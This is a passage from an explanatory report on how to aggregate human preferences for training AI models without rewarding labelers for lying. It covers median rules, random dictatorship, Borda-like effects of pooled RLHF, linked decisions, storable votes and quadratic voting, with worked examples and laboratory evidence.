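If every voter reports honestly, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which become 12.5, 12.5 and 75 when scaled to use up the budget of 100. If voter 1 instead reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians are 10, 10 and 30. Scaling doubles these to 20, 20 and 60, exactly what voter 1 wanted.

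### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use coordinate-wise medians in RLHF. They call their algorithm Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. The setting is the same as for their other results, with $k$ labelers, $n$ comparisons from each and $d$ features. The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each labeler, estimate the weights that make that person's answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
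2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that fit the answers reasonably well. The set shrinks as the labeler judges more pairs.
3. Choose one plausible set of weights for each labeler and take the median weight on every feature. Do this for all possible combinations, to get a collection of candidate medians.
4. For each way the model could behave, calculate its value under the least favourable candidate.
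5. Choose the behaviour whose worst case is best.

The median limits what a labeler can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three labelers give warmth weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Both the mean and the median are 0.3, so the model should be warm. If the first labeler claims a weight of −2, the median stays at 0.3, but the mean falls to −0.3, and a method based on the mean would make the model cold. The pessimism in steps 4 and 5 instead keeps the algorithm from choosing behaviour that looks good only because there is little data about it.

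#### The hyperrectangle assumption

The algorithm's guarantees require the average feature levels that the model can achieve to form a hyperrectangle (a box in any number of dimensions), which means the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the range available for the others. The best model for a given set of weights then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. With unlimited data and an odd number of labelers, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature is desirable. This is how it avoids the $1/k$ bound on strategyproof methods.

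Real features often conflict. Suppose that on borderline requests a model can be fully helpful or fully cautious, but not both, and the algorithm chooses whichever feature has the larger median weight:

| | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Median with honest reports** | **0.5** | **0.6** |
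| Labeler 1, lying | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Median after the lie** | **0.7** | **0.6** |

Honest reports produce a cautious model. Labeler 1 prefers a helpful one and gets one by exaggerating, because the outcome now depends on the sizes of the medians as well as their signs. The box assumption excludes this situation, but trade-offs between helpfulness and caution are among the main things people disagree about.

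#### The bounds

If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof under the box assumption. In practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, and an estimation error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. A labeler may therefore gain a little by exaggerating. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gain from lying} \le C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

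where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is larger when labeler $i$'s comparisons give poor coverage of the ways the model might behave. Labelers can't change $\kappa_i$ through their answers, since it depends only on which pairs the developer shows them. Ignoring the constants, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain.

The remaining lies are fairly harmless. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeler's dominant strategy, if it isn't honesty, never reverses the sign of a weight. It can only overstate how much the labeler likes or dislikes a feature, which makes the algorithm less likely to get the sign wrong.

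The bound on the average benefit lost per labeler has two parts:

$$\text{lost welfare} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa^{*}$ describes how well the comparisons cover the best possible model, for the labeler whose data cover it least well. The left term comes from using a median instead of a mean and shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The right term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. To keep the right term constant when the number of labelers doubles, each labeler must judge about four times as many pairs, or about eight times as many judgments in total. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm might need far fewer judgments in practice. Even so, it suits a small panel of labelers who each judge many pairs better than a large crowd who each judge a few.

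The left-hand part also relies on a step in the proof where Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median weight approaches the mean weight as the group grows. That is true when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not when they are lopsided. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, however many people the developer recruits. The algorithm would give the model as much of the feature as possible, although the group as a whole would be better off with as little as possible. The median does not reflect how strongly the minority objects, so the claimed convergence to the best model requires opinions to be roughly balanced around the mean.

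The 2025 preprint supports the algorithm only with proofs and reports no tests on people, stored data or simulated labelers. The abstract of Kleine Buening and colleagues' version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, mentions no experiments either.

#### Voting on requests instead of features

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids the box assumption by changing what people vote on. For each request the model will face, its rule considers two possible responses and uses each person's weights only to work out which one they would choose. The majority then decides that request. Exaggeration gains nothing, because strong and weak preferences each count as one vote. The paper proves that, for any combination of these decisions, some model can produce the same overall effect on welfare or come arbitrarily close to it.

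This result assumes that the developer already knows the weights people report, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with errors in estimating them. The paper applies its methods to stored human preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot responses and trolley problems, but stored answers cannot show whether people would lie under a new rule.

Both methods treat labelers' wishes as equally important. If the developer wants factual accuracy instead, a median can waste expertise. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) argues that a median causes a lasting loss because it never gives full weight to the most accurate worker.

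### Mean and median voting in the laboratory

When everybody understands the mean rule, almost everybody has an incentive to exaggerate. In the refusal example, the contributors at 2 and 4 would report 1, those at 6 and 9 would report 10, and the one at 5 would report 3 to bring the mean to 5. Nobody could then move the mean closer to the score they wanted by changing only their own report, but the five reports would be very poor evidence of what people wanted.

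Puppe and Rollmann tested whether people behave like this. In 2015 they recruited 120 participants, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and put them in groups of five. Each group repeatedly divided 100 units among three projects. Half the groups used the mean, and the rest used the median scaled to fit the budget. In some rounds participants knew only their own ideal allocation, while in others they knew everyone's.

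The researchers assigned each participant an ideal allocation and paid them according to how close the group's decision came to it. Participants received between about €0.14 and €2 per round, plus a flat €5 for attending, and earned €13.98 on average. The payments gave them a reason to care about the outcome but did not separately reward honesty.

| | Mean | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that matched the voter's true ideal | 6.2% | 19.0% |
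| Rounds with the result that honest voting would have given | 0% | 13.5% |
| Rounds in which no other result would have suited everyone better | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| Average payment per round | €0.33 | €0.39 |

Participants quickly learned to exploit the mean rule. When they knew only their own ideals, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Across all rounds, 36% of votes exactly matched the strategy that theory predicts, which usually meant giving everything to one project.

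The median did better on honesty and welfare, but four in five votes were still false. The scaling does not explain these false votes, although it makes lying profitable in some cases, such as voter 1's in the budget example. Honesty was the natural strategy for 18 of the 20 roles in the experiment, and nobody placed in voter 1's position or a similar one found the profitable lie.

A better explanation is that many lies do the liar no harm. Under a median, the contributor who wants 9 can report 7, 8 or 10 with the same result. Puppe and Rollmann found that 60% of votes under the scaled median were best responses if everyone else was honest, although most of those votes were dishonest. People whose vote was likely to decide the outcome were honest more often. When they knew everyone's ideals, they voted honestly 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Some participants said in a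 questionnaire that they had tried to "irritate the others".

Strategyproofness doesn't make honesty strictly better for people whose exact answers have no effect. The group's decision may still be good, but a developer who kept the individual answers to study minority views or train another model would have poor data.

A median rule can also produce a bad result if people expect others to lie. If all five contributors report 10, the result is 10, and no one contributor can change it. Puppe and Rollmann found little evidence of this problem. When participants knew everyone's ideals, 89% of the median groups' decisions could not be improved in a way that suited everyone, compared with 65% of the mean groups' decisions.

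*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports an earlier experiment in which people chose the quantity of a single public good by averaging their votes. The experimenters also assigned each person's preference, so they could compare it with the vote. Puppe and Rollmann consider their results for the mean consistent with that study, in that people exaggerate when it is easy to see which way to do so. They also cite a 2014 thesis by Block that compared the two rules on a single scale, where the median is strategyproof. There too, many people whose votes could not change the result did not vote honestly.

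The evidence against the mean probably applies to unpaid contributors too, because anyone who cares about the outcome has the same reason to exaggerate. The honesty rate under the median is harder to generalize, because a student has no personal attachment to an ideal allocation assigned by a researcher, whereas a contributor may dislike misstating a moral view even when it makes no difference. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022), a later field experiment, let students divide real money between a campus bike shop and a garden, but it compared turnout under the two rules.

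### Whether people recognise a strategyproof rule

People also lie under strategyproof rules, even when lying can hurt them. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied a strategyproof match for graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship, and many ranked it higher without the scholarship, although the money came with no conditions. The match affected their careers, and nobody was paid for honesty. Misreporting was more common among weaker applicants, who may have thought that asking for less would improve their chances.

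Brânzei and Procaccia (2015), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, ask why participants should believe that a mechanism rewards honesty. They propose designing rules whose truthfulness a computer can check efficiently, and test the idea on the library problem. This could help a suspicious campaign group with technical staff, but an ordinary contributor would still have to trust whoever ran the check.

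Another response is to make the rule easier to understand. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li called a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the moment a person first departs from it, the best result they could get by departing is no better than the worst they could get by sticking to it. A second-price auction with sealed bids fails this test, but an auction in which the price climbs and bidders drop out passes, because staying in beyond what the item is worth to you can only lose you money. In Li's laboratory experiments, which paid participants according to their results, people followed the honest strategy more often in the climbing-price auction.

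A median vote with sealed ballots fails Li's test. The contributor at 6 could report honestly and get 2, if most of the others want 2, or could report 10 and get exactly 6, if most of the others want 6. An ordinary yes-or-no majority vote fails for the same reason, so a rule can fail the test without baffling people, though they have to reason about what others might do before they can see that lying is pointless. A developer could help by describing the menu: the other reports fix a range, and the rule gives you the point in that range closest to the number you enter.

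## Random dictatorship

Median rules need preferences that fit on a scale, but random dictatorship, in which the organiser draws one ballot and adopts whatever it asks for, works with preferences of any kind. Let $\lambda_i$ be the chance that the organiser draws contributor $i$'s ballot, $b_i$. The contributor's expected benefit is

$$\lambda_i\,u_i(b_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \lambda_j\,u_i(b_j)$$

Contributor $i$ controls only the left-hand term, which is largest when $b_i$ is their true favourite. They do not need to guess how others will vote or know each ballot's chance of being drawn, provided the organiser fixed those chances before seeing any ballots. If the organiser gave better odds to ballots that looked reasonable, contributors would have an incentive to submit such ballots even when they preferred something else.

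Under a median, many of Puppe and Rollmann's participants misreported because doing so didn't make the outcome worse for them. In a random dictatorship, a false ballot always lowers the contributor's expected value, by $\lambda_i$ times the difference in value between their favourite and the outcome they named. Among 1,000 contributors with equal chances, that is a thousandth of the difference, which may be too little to make a bored person think carefully, and an annotator who doesn't care about the outcome loses nothing.

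Groups can still gain by lying together. Suppose ten contributors each have a favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.9. If they vote honestly, each expects a benefit of 0.1. If they all name the second choice, each gets 0.9. However, each has an incentive to break this agreement, because anyone who votes for their favourite while the others keep to it expects 0.91.

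### Why Gibbard's theorem singles it out

Gibbard's 1977 theorem limits designers to lotteries over rules that either depend on one person's ballot or choose between two options fixed beforehand. Most of these lotteries violate unanimity, the modest requirement that an option must win for certain if it is everyone's favourite. A lottery that sometimes chooses between only A and B fails when everyone's favourite is C, and a lottery that draws a person and tosses a coin between their top two options also fails. The only lotteries that satisfy unanimity draw a person, with chances fixed in advance, and choose that person's favourite.

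Like the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, this argument does not cover restricted sets of preferences. When preferences are single-peaked, for example, the median can also be strategyproof and unanimous.

### Experiments with drawn ballots

In one group of Vossler and colleagues' Quebec experiment, the organisers used a random dictatorship, settling votes by drawing one poker chip. Members of this group received a flat fee and valued the projects about as highly as the other paying groups did, which suggests that they took the draw seriously. But each vote had only two options, so a majority vote would also have been strategyproof.

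Besides the auctions described earlier, Shengwu Li's experiments tested a lottery in which people took turns choosing prizes in a random order. Participants made more mistakes when they had to submit a ranking in advance than when they picked from the remaining prizes on their turn. The prizes were sums of money, so participants must have known which one they preferred.

An organiser could apply this lesson by picking one contributor at random and then asking what that person wants. The chosen person would have no strategy to work out. But the organiser would learn nothing about what the others wanted, and everyone would have to trust that the draw was fair.

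### The impact vector

A language model answers many kinds of requests, so it is not obvious what adopting one person's favourite model would involve. Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia simplify the question in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by describing a model by its effects on people's welfare.

They assume that every request has two possible responses with measurable features. For request $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the features of response 1 minus those of response 2. Person $n$ has a weight for each feature, $\theta_n$, and gains $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$ if the model gives response 1 instead of response 2. The model has its own weights, $\theta$, and gives response 1 with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, where $\sigma(x) = e^x/(1+e^x)$. Its *impact vector* is an average over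 all the requests it will face:

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Suppose there are two equally common requests, and people care about how detailed and how cautious the answers are:

| | Extra detail in response 1 | Extra caution in response 1 | Chance of response 1 | Contribution to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 2 | −1 | 80% | (0.6, −0.3) |
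| Request 2 | 0 | 2 | 60% | (0, 0.2) |
| **Average** | | | | **(0.3, −0.05)** |

Multiplying the impact by a person's weights gives their welfare relative to a model that chooses by coin toss. Somebody who values each feature at 1 gains 0.25, while somebody who values only caution loses 0.05.

This description is useful because welfare is proportional to a model's impact, though not to its weights. The expected welfare from a lottery over several models therefore depends only on their average impact.

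### Building the lottery into one model

In the previous section's rule, people vote on each request and the majority decides. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that other ways of counting the votes are also strategyproof, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely and a response everyone votes for always wins. One such rule is proportional, so if 70% of people prefer response 1, the model gives it 70% of the time.

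The proportional rule has the same effect as drawing a new person for every request. Each person's welfare is also the same, on average, as if one person were drawn to settle all the requests. The risks differ, though, because a single draw could put an extremist in charge of the whole model.

A developer does not need to hold a draw at all, or to train a separate model for each person. The paper shows how to build the lottery into one model:

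1. For each person, calculate the impact of a model that always gives the response they prefer.
2. Average these impacts, using the lottery's chances.
3. Find the model weights that produce this average impact.

The last step works because any average of achievable impacts is either achievable or on the edge of what is achievable. The paper also proves that $\psi$ is the slope of a bowl-shaped function, so each impact inside the edge corresponds to exactly one set of weights (ignoring changes that affect no request), which a standard minimisation can find. An impact on the edge would require infinitely large weights, but a model can come as close to it as the developer likes. The average lies on the edge when everyone agrees about every request, for example, because a Bradley-Terry model with finite weights always has some chance of giving the other response.

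To match a 70–30 split on a single request, the model needs to score response 1 about 0.85 points higher. With many requests that share features, it may not match the vote on each one. It only reproduces each person's total welfare, so someone might do better on medical questions and worse on political ones.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

The method above treats every request as a choice between two responses. Real requests have countless possible responses, and pairwise comparisons may not reveal which one each person likes best. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that this makes it impossible to recover a full random dictatorship from pooled data.

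Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the pooled comparisons look identical. But a random dictatorship would pick A or C in the first population and B or C in the second. To run one, a developer must ask people for their favourite, or keep enough of each person's comparisons together to work it out.

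Kim and colleagues also propose an approximation that uses only pooled data. If 30% of people prefer A to B, then A can be the favourite of at most 30%. Their method finds the lowest such upper limit for each response and gives the response a probability proportional to that limit. In both of the populations above, each response gets a probability of one third, including the one that is nobody's favourite.

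This approximation limits what a group can gain by lying, though it is not fully strategyproof. A group with a share $w$ of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most $(1+w)/2$, so 20% of the population could raise it to 60%. Random dictatorship would give the same group's favourite exactly 20%.

Kim and colleagues simulated manipulation using 1,297 people's stored rankings of 20 films. When one group lied, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under ordinary RLHF and less than 0.1 under a version of their method that leans slightly towards popular options. The lies were simulated, so the results measure how much a lie could achieve but not how often people would try one.

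### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose nine people mildly prefer outcome A, while one person has a great deal at stake:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine people | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| The tenth person | −5 | +5 |
| **Total** | **−4.1** | **+4.1** |

The lottery picks A nine times in ten, for an expected total of −3.28. A coin toss would give an expected total of zero. Majority voting would be worse than the lottery, since it would always pick A.

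*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a plausible case in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Leaving the grants out makes the chatbot slightly better for most users, but it could stop some poorer students from finding out that they can afford college.

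If benefits can't be negative, random dictatorship with $k$ people and equal chances guarantees an expected total of at least $1/k$ of the best possible. This is because the lottery picks each person's favourite outcome at least $1/k$ of the time, and that outcome is worth at least as much to them as the one with the highest total. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved a ceiling of $1/k$ for strategyproof methods, so no rule covered by their proof has a better worst case.

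The guarantee disappears when outcomes can make people worse off than the baseline. The lottery can even miss a bargain between two people. In this example, each number shows what a person gains if the model answers yes, and answering no reverses the sign:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +3 | +2 |
| Person 2 | −2 | −3 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **−1** |

The best model answers yes to request 1 and no to request 2, for a total of 2. Person 1 would answer yes to both, and person 2 would answer no to both. Either choice gives a total of zero, so the lottery achieves none of the available benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that changing the odds cannot remove the problem. For any odds the designer fixes in advance, some set of preferences would leave the lottery with less than 1% of the best total, and the same is true for any other positive share.

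### Results on stored human choices

The same paper estimates how much welfare the lottery loses with more typical preferences, using choices people made in four earlier projects. The researchers estimated each person's feature weights from their choices, built the equal-chance lottery into a single model, and compared its total welfare with the best possible total.

| Decisions | Data | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
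|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | About 400 comparisons per person | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Which chatbot response is better | 2,387 annotators from five countries | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Which organisation should receive donated food | 19 people involved with a food charity, 45 comparisons each | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom a driverless car should spare (trolley problems) | People who answered 100 to 500 questions | 41.8% | 41 points |

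A margin of 60 points corresponds to an 80–20 split. The lottery lost less when people agreed more about the decisions, and no dataset came close to the worst case. When people's choices closely followed their preferences, welfare also varied less from person to person under the lottery than under the best-total model or RLHF. Under all three methods, though, some people in the chatbot data would have been better off with a coin toss.

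A loss of 42% is still large, and some of these losses may come from choosing at random rather than from requiring honesty. If everyone feels equally strongly about a request that splits them 80–20, majority voting gets the best total, and the lottery loses 40% of that total by giving the minority's answer one time in five. Majority voting on each request is also strategyproof under the paper's assumptions, but the experiments did not include it.

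The figures also depend on how well the estimated weights describe people. For a sample of 200 participants in the trolley study, the weights predicted only 60% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 88% for kidneys. Allowing for more complicated preferences made little difference to the welfare results.

None of this tests anyone's incentive to lie, because the participants didn't know about the lottery when they answered and couldn't gain money or influence by lying. The August 2026 version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* acknowledges that misreporting "is not a major issue for chatbots" at present, but predicts that it will matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

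### Objections to settling values by lot

Choosing a single winner can be arbitrary, which is also the objection many people would raise to settling a moral question by chance. Kim and colleagues point out that if a population is almost evenly divided between two responses, ordinary RLHF with no restraint on optimisation always produces the more popular one, and a tiny change in opinion is enough to make it always produce the other. The same change would barely alter the probabilities in a lottery.

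*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) also favours lotteries when there is no clear winner, such as when one majority prefers red to blue, another blue to green, and a third green to red. It recommends a *maximal lottery*, which uses chance in such cases but always picks an option that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one. This respects majorities better than random dictatorship does, but it is not strategyproof. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose the head-to-head winner when one exists and also guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share, so designers have to decide which they value more.

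A more practical worry is that if 2% of people want a model to insult religious minorities, a proportional model will do so 2% of the time. A developer can rule out some responses before the vote without giving contributors a reason to lie about the rest, but this gives considerable power to whoever decides what is acceptable. Rejecting ballots after the draw would be worse, because contributors would start naming outcomes they expected the developer to accept.

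Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set the lottery's odds. They reply that ordinary RLHF already gives some people more influence than others through the choice of annotators, and that a lottery at least makes those choices visible. An open lottery is also vulnerable to false identities, since each extra account gives its owner another chance of being drawn.

Lotteries are harder to use for a written constitution because it should be coherent. Drawing a different contributor for each principle could produce a document that contradicts itself, while drawing one contributor for the whole document gives that person enormous power. The two methods are equivalent on average only if people judge each principle independently, and according to Stanford's chapter, they often don't.

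### Whether pooled RLHF rewards lying

Results about ordinary RLHF, in which the developer pools everyone's comparisons, seem to conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that people can manipulate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it affects welfare in the same way as drawing a random labeler for every request, and that it becomes strategyproof as label noise approaches zero.

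Under the Borda count, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Suppose one of the blue supporters then falsely claims to prefer green to red:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with honest answers | 7 | 6 | 2 |
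| Points after the lie | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If the model always gives the answer with the most points, the liar gains, because the lie turns a certain win for red into a tie between red and blue.

Now suppose that every request offers two of the three colours, chosen at random, and the model copies a random person's preference between them. Each colour's chance of being picked is then its points divided by 15. The lie leaves blue's chance at 6/15, lowers red's from 7/15 to 6/15, and raises green's from 2/15 to 3/15. The liar is worse off, because they have exchanged a 1/15 chance of their second choice for a 1/15 chance of their last choice.

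Both results can be right because they start from the same points, and whether lying helps a labeler depends on how the model uses those points. RLHF can reproduce the random-labeler rule because fitting a Bradley-Terry model makes each colour's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

Noisy labels give people another way to gain, even if the model answers in proportion. Someone with a one-point preference who labels honestly would choose the response they prefer only 73% of the time. By choosing it every time, they pull the trained model further towards their own view. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration always helps the person doing it, and that exaggerating more always helps them more.

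This is lying only in a technical sense, because the person always chooses the response they really prefer. If everyone did it, the labels would have no noise and the system would become strategyproof. But the developer would lose information about how strongly people feel, because a one-point preference and a five-point preference would produce the same label.

The results rely on different assumptions, and real training satisfies few of them exactly:

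| | Borda result | Random-labeler result | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | Each response can have any score | Scores and people's benefits are weighted sums of fixed features | Training often changes the features a model uses |
| **Comparisons** | Labelers compare every pair equally often | Training requests match those the model later receives | Developers may oversample long or controversial responses, and users' requests change |
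| **Labels** | Noise is allowed | Strategyproofness requires labels without noise | People are inconsistent |
| **Model's answers** | Always the top-scoring response | In proportion, between two responses | Somewhere in between, among many responses |

The random-labeler result also matches a random dictatorship exactly only if everyone has the same share of the labels on every request. But Stanford's chapter notes that different groups of annotators often judge different material. Labels are also noisy, which the kidney study measured directly. Its participants changed their answer 6.9% of the time when they saw an identical question again.

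How the model chooses its responses matters most. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original version, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that a model gives the top-scoring response nearly all the time only if this penalty is negligible. An ordinarily trained model therefore falls between always choosing the top response and answering in proportion. The strategyproofness proof covers neither this intermediate behaviour nor noisy labels, so developers should assume that people can manipulate pooled RLHF. How much a typical labeler could gain by lying is unknown, since both results are mathematical and neither paper tested whether people lie.

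## Fixed budgets of votes

Medians, majority votes and random dictatorship keep people honest about which outcome they prefer, but they ignore how strongly people prefer it. If people rate their feelings from 1 to 10, anyone who wants more influence will answer 10, because they give up nothing by doing so. Giving everyone the same fixed budget of votes to spread over many questions discourages exaggeration without using money, because putting more votes on one question leaves fewer for the others. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still applies, but a budget can reduce what people gain by lying.

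### Linking decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a very general result of this kind in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). In their opening example, two people choose between options $a$ and $b$. Each person favours one with strength 1 or 2, and the four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. When the two disagree, the designer would like to side with whoever cares more. But anyone asked about their strength would say 2, so with a single decision the designer can do no better than take a vote and toss a coin if it is tied.

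Now suppose there are two decisions. Person 1 wants $a$ both times, with strength 2 on the first decision and 1 on the second. Person 2 wants $b$ both times, with strengths 1 and 2. Coin tosses would give each of them an expected benefit of 1.5. If the designer instead asks each person which decision matters more, each wins the one they name and gets 2. If person 1 lied and named the second decision, both decisions would be tied again, and person 1's expected benefit would fall to 1.5.

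The general mechanism links $K$ decisions of the same type. Each person must report each kind of preference exactly as often as the designer expects it to occur, so in this example a quarter of their reports must be "strongly for $a$". The designer then makes the choices that would be best if all the reports were true. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as $K$ grows, people who report as truthfully as the quota allows get almost what they would if everyone were honest, whatever the others do. The possible gain from lying, alone or in a group, also shrinks towards zero.

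The quota forces some lies, because nobody's real preferences will match it exactly. The share of decisions affected shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of decisions, so quadrupling $K$ roughly halves it. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) found that one bound in the original paper was too tight, but confirmed that the share of lies still approaches zero as $K$ grows.

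The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the designer knows how often each preference occurs, and that a person's preferences are independent from one decision to the next and independent of other people's. With three or more people, the mechanism also guards against collusion by checking whether a group's reports look independent of everyone else's and replacing those that fail with random ones. Honest annotators could fail this check if they share a political outlook.

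### Five strong marks for twenty comparisons

Suppose an annotator judges 20 pairs of responses and must mark exactly five judgments as strong. The developer counts a strong judgment as three ordinary ones. Getting their way is worth 3 to the annotator on five of the pairs and 1 on the other 15. Marking a judgment as strong raises the annotator's chance of getting their way on that pair by 10 percentage points.

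| Strong marks | Expected gain from the marks |
|---|---|
| On the five pairs that matter most | 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 |
| On four of those and one other | 4 × 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3 |
| On all 20, if there were no limit | 5 × 0.1 × 3 + 15 × 0.1 × 1 = 3.0 |

Without a limit, the annotator would mark every pair, and the developer would learn nothing from the marks. If only five marks are allowed, the annotator does best by marking the five pairs that matter most.

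If annotators must mark exactly five of 20 pairs as mattering strongly, one who feels strongly about eight has to leave three of them unmarked, and one who feels strongly about only two has to overstate three others. If each pair independently has a one-in-four chance of mattering strongly, an annotator will have to misreport about 1.5 of the 20 pairs on average, or 7.6%. With 320 pairs and 80 marks, the average falls to 1.9% of pairs.

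This improvement depends on the developer setting the right quota. If an annotator feels strongly about half of all pairs, a quota of one quarter will hide about a quarter of their judgments however many pairs they see. The developer can't learn the right quota by asking annotators, because people who want more influence will ask for more marks.

Honest marking also requires the annotator to expect a mark to make the same difference on every pair. Suppose nearly all the other annotators agree on one important pair, so a mark there would raise the chance of success by only 2 percentage points. That mark would be worth 0.06, while a mark on a closely contested pair that matters little would be worth 0.1. The annotator does better by moving the mark to the contested pair, and the developer then mistakes a close contest for a strong feeling. Training a reward model also violates the theorem's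 assumption that the decisions are separate.

An indifferent annotator who only wants to finish can mark the first five pairs as strong and satisfy the quota perfectly.

### Storable votes

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposed a simpler budget for committees that meet regularly, with the European Central Bank's Governing Council as the main example. At each meeting, members vote yes or no on one proposal. Every member gets one new vote per meeting and can cast it or save it for later. The side with more votes wins.

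With two members and two meetings, if a member's strength of feeling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best strategy is to vote at the first meeting when it is above 0.5 and otherwise save the vote. This holds whatever the other member does, and both members expect to do better than under ordinary voting. In larger groups, the best number of votes to cast also depends on how likely those votes are to change the result and on how many votes the others have saved.

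In Casella's two-meeting example, storable votes fail to improve on ordinary voting for groups of three or five, because members use up their remaining votes at the last meeting. If one of three members has saved a vote, that person can tie with the other two and win on a coin toss without caring more than they do.

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested the idea on 182 students at two Californian universities. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Everyone had one regular vote for each proposal, plus two or three bonus votes to use at any time. Each student saw on a computer how much they would gain if the current proposal went their way, and the researchers paid them according to their total gains. Average earnings were about $25 an hour.

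The researchers measured results on a scale where 0% means settling every disagreement by chance and 100% means always siding with those who had more at stake. Storable votes scored 38 points higher than ordinary voting would have in pairs and 4 points higher in groups of six, but 3 points lower in groups of three. These results were close to the theoretical predictions, although the students did not follow the strategy the predictions assumed. Under that strategy, students in pairs with two proposals would never have split their bonus votes, but many cast one of them when the stakes were moderate. Most simply used more votes when more was at stake, which was enough to produce nearly all of the predicted gain.

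The payments were a substitute for caring about the outcome, not a direct reward for honesty, so the results may apply to unpaid contributors who care about a constitution. They do not apply to annotators who are indifferent to it. The students also knew exactly how much each decision was worth to them, and the software did not let them vote against their own side. The experiment therefore tested how people divide a limited number of votes among decisions, but not whether they would lie about which side they were on.

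A budget can also help a minority that would always lose under ordinary voting. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) reports experiments in which minorities won some decisions by saving votes for them, mainly when they felt strongly and the majority did not.

### Quadratic voting with free credits

Under quadratic voting, $n$ votes on an issue cost $n^2$ credits, so each additional vote costs more than the last. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four.

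Let $B$ be a voter's budget, $v_j$ how strongly they feel about issue $j$, and $p_j$ how much they think each extra vote improves their chance of winning on it. If $p_j$ stays the same however many votes they cast, their best number of votes is

$$n_j = p_j v_j \sqrt{\frac{B}{\sum_k (p_k v_k)^2}}$$

When every $p_j$ is the same, votes are proportional to strength of feeling. At a flat price per vote, the same person would put everything on one issue. In this example, a contributor has 84 credits to divide among three proposed principles:

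| Principle | Strength of feeling | Votes if every contest is equally close | Votes if a vote on privacy has a quarter of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 4 | 8 (64 credits) | 3.7 (14 credits) |
| Political balance | 2 | 4 (16 credits) | 7.5 (56 credits) |
| Humour | 1 | 2 (4 credits) | 3.7 (14 credits) |

If the contributor expects privacy to win easily, they give it no more votes than humour, even though they care about it four times as much.

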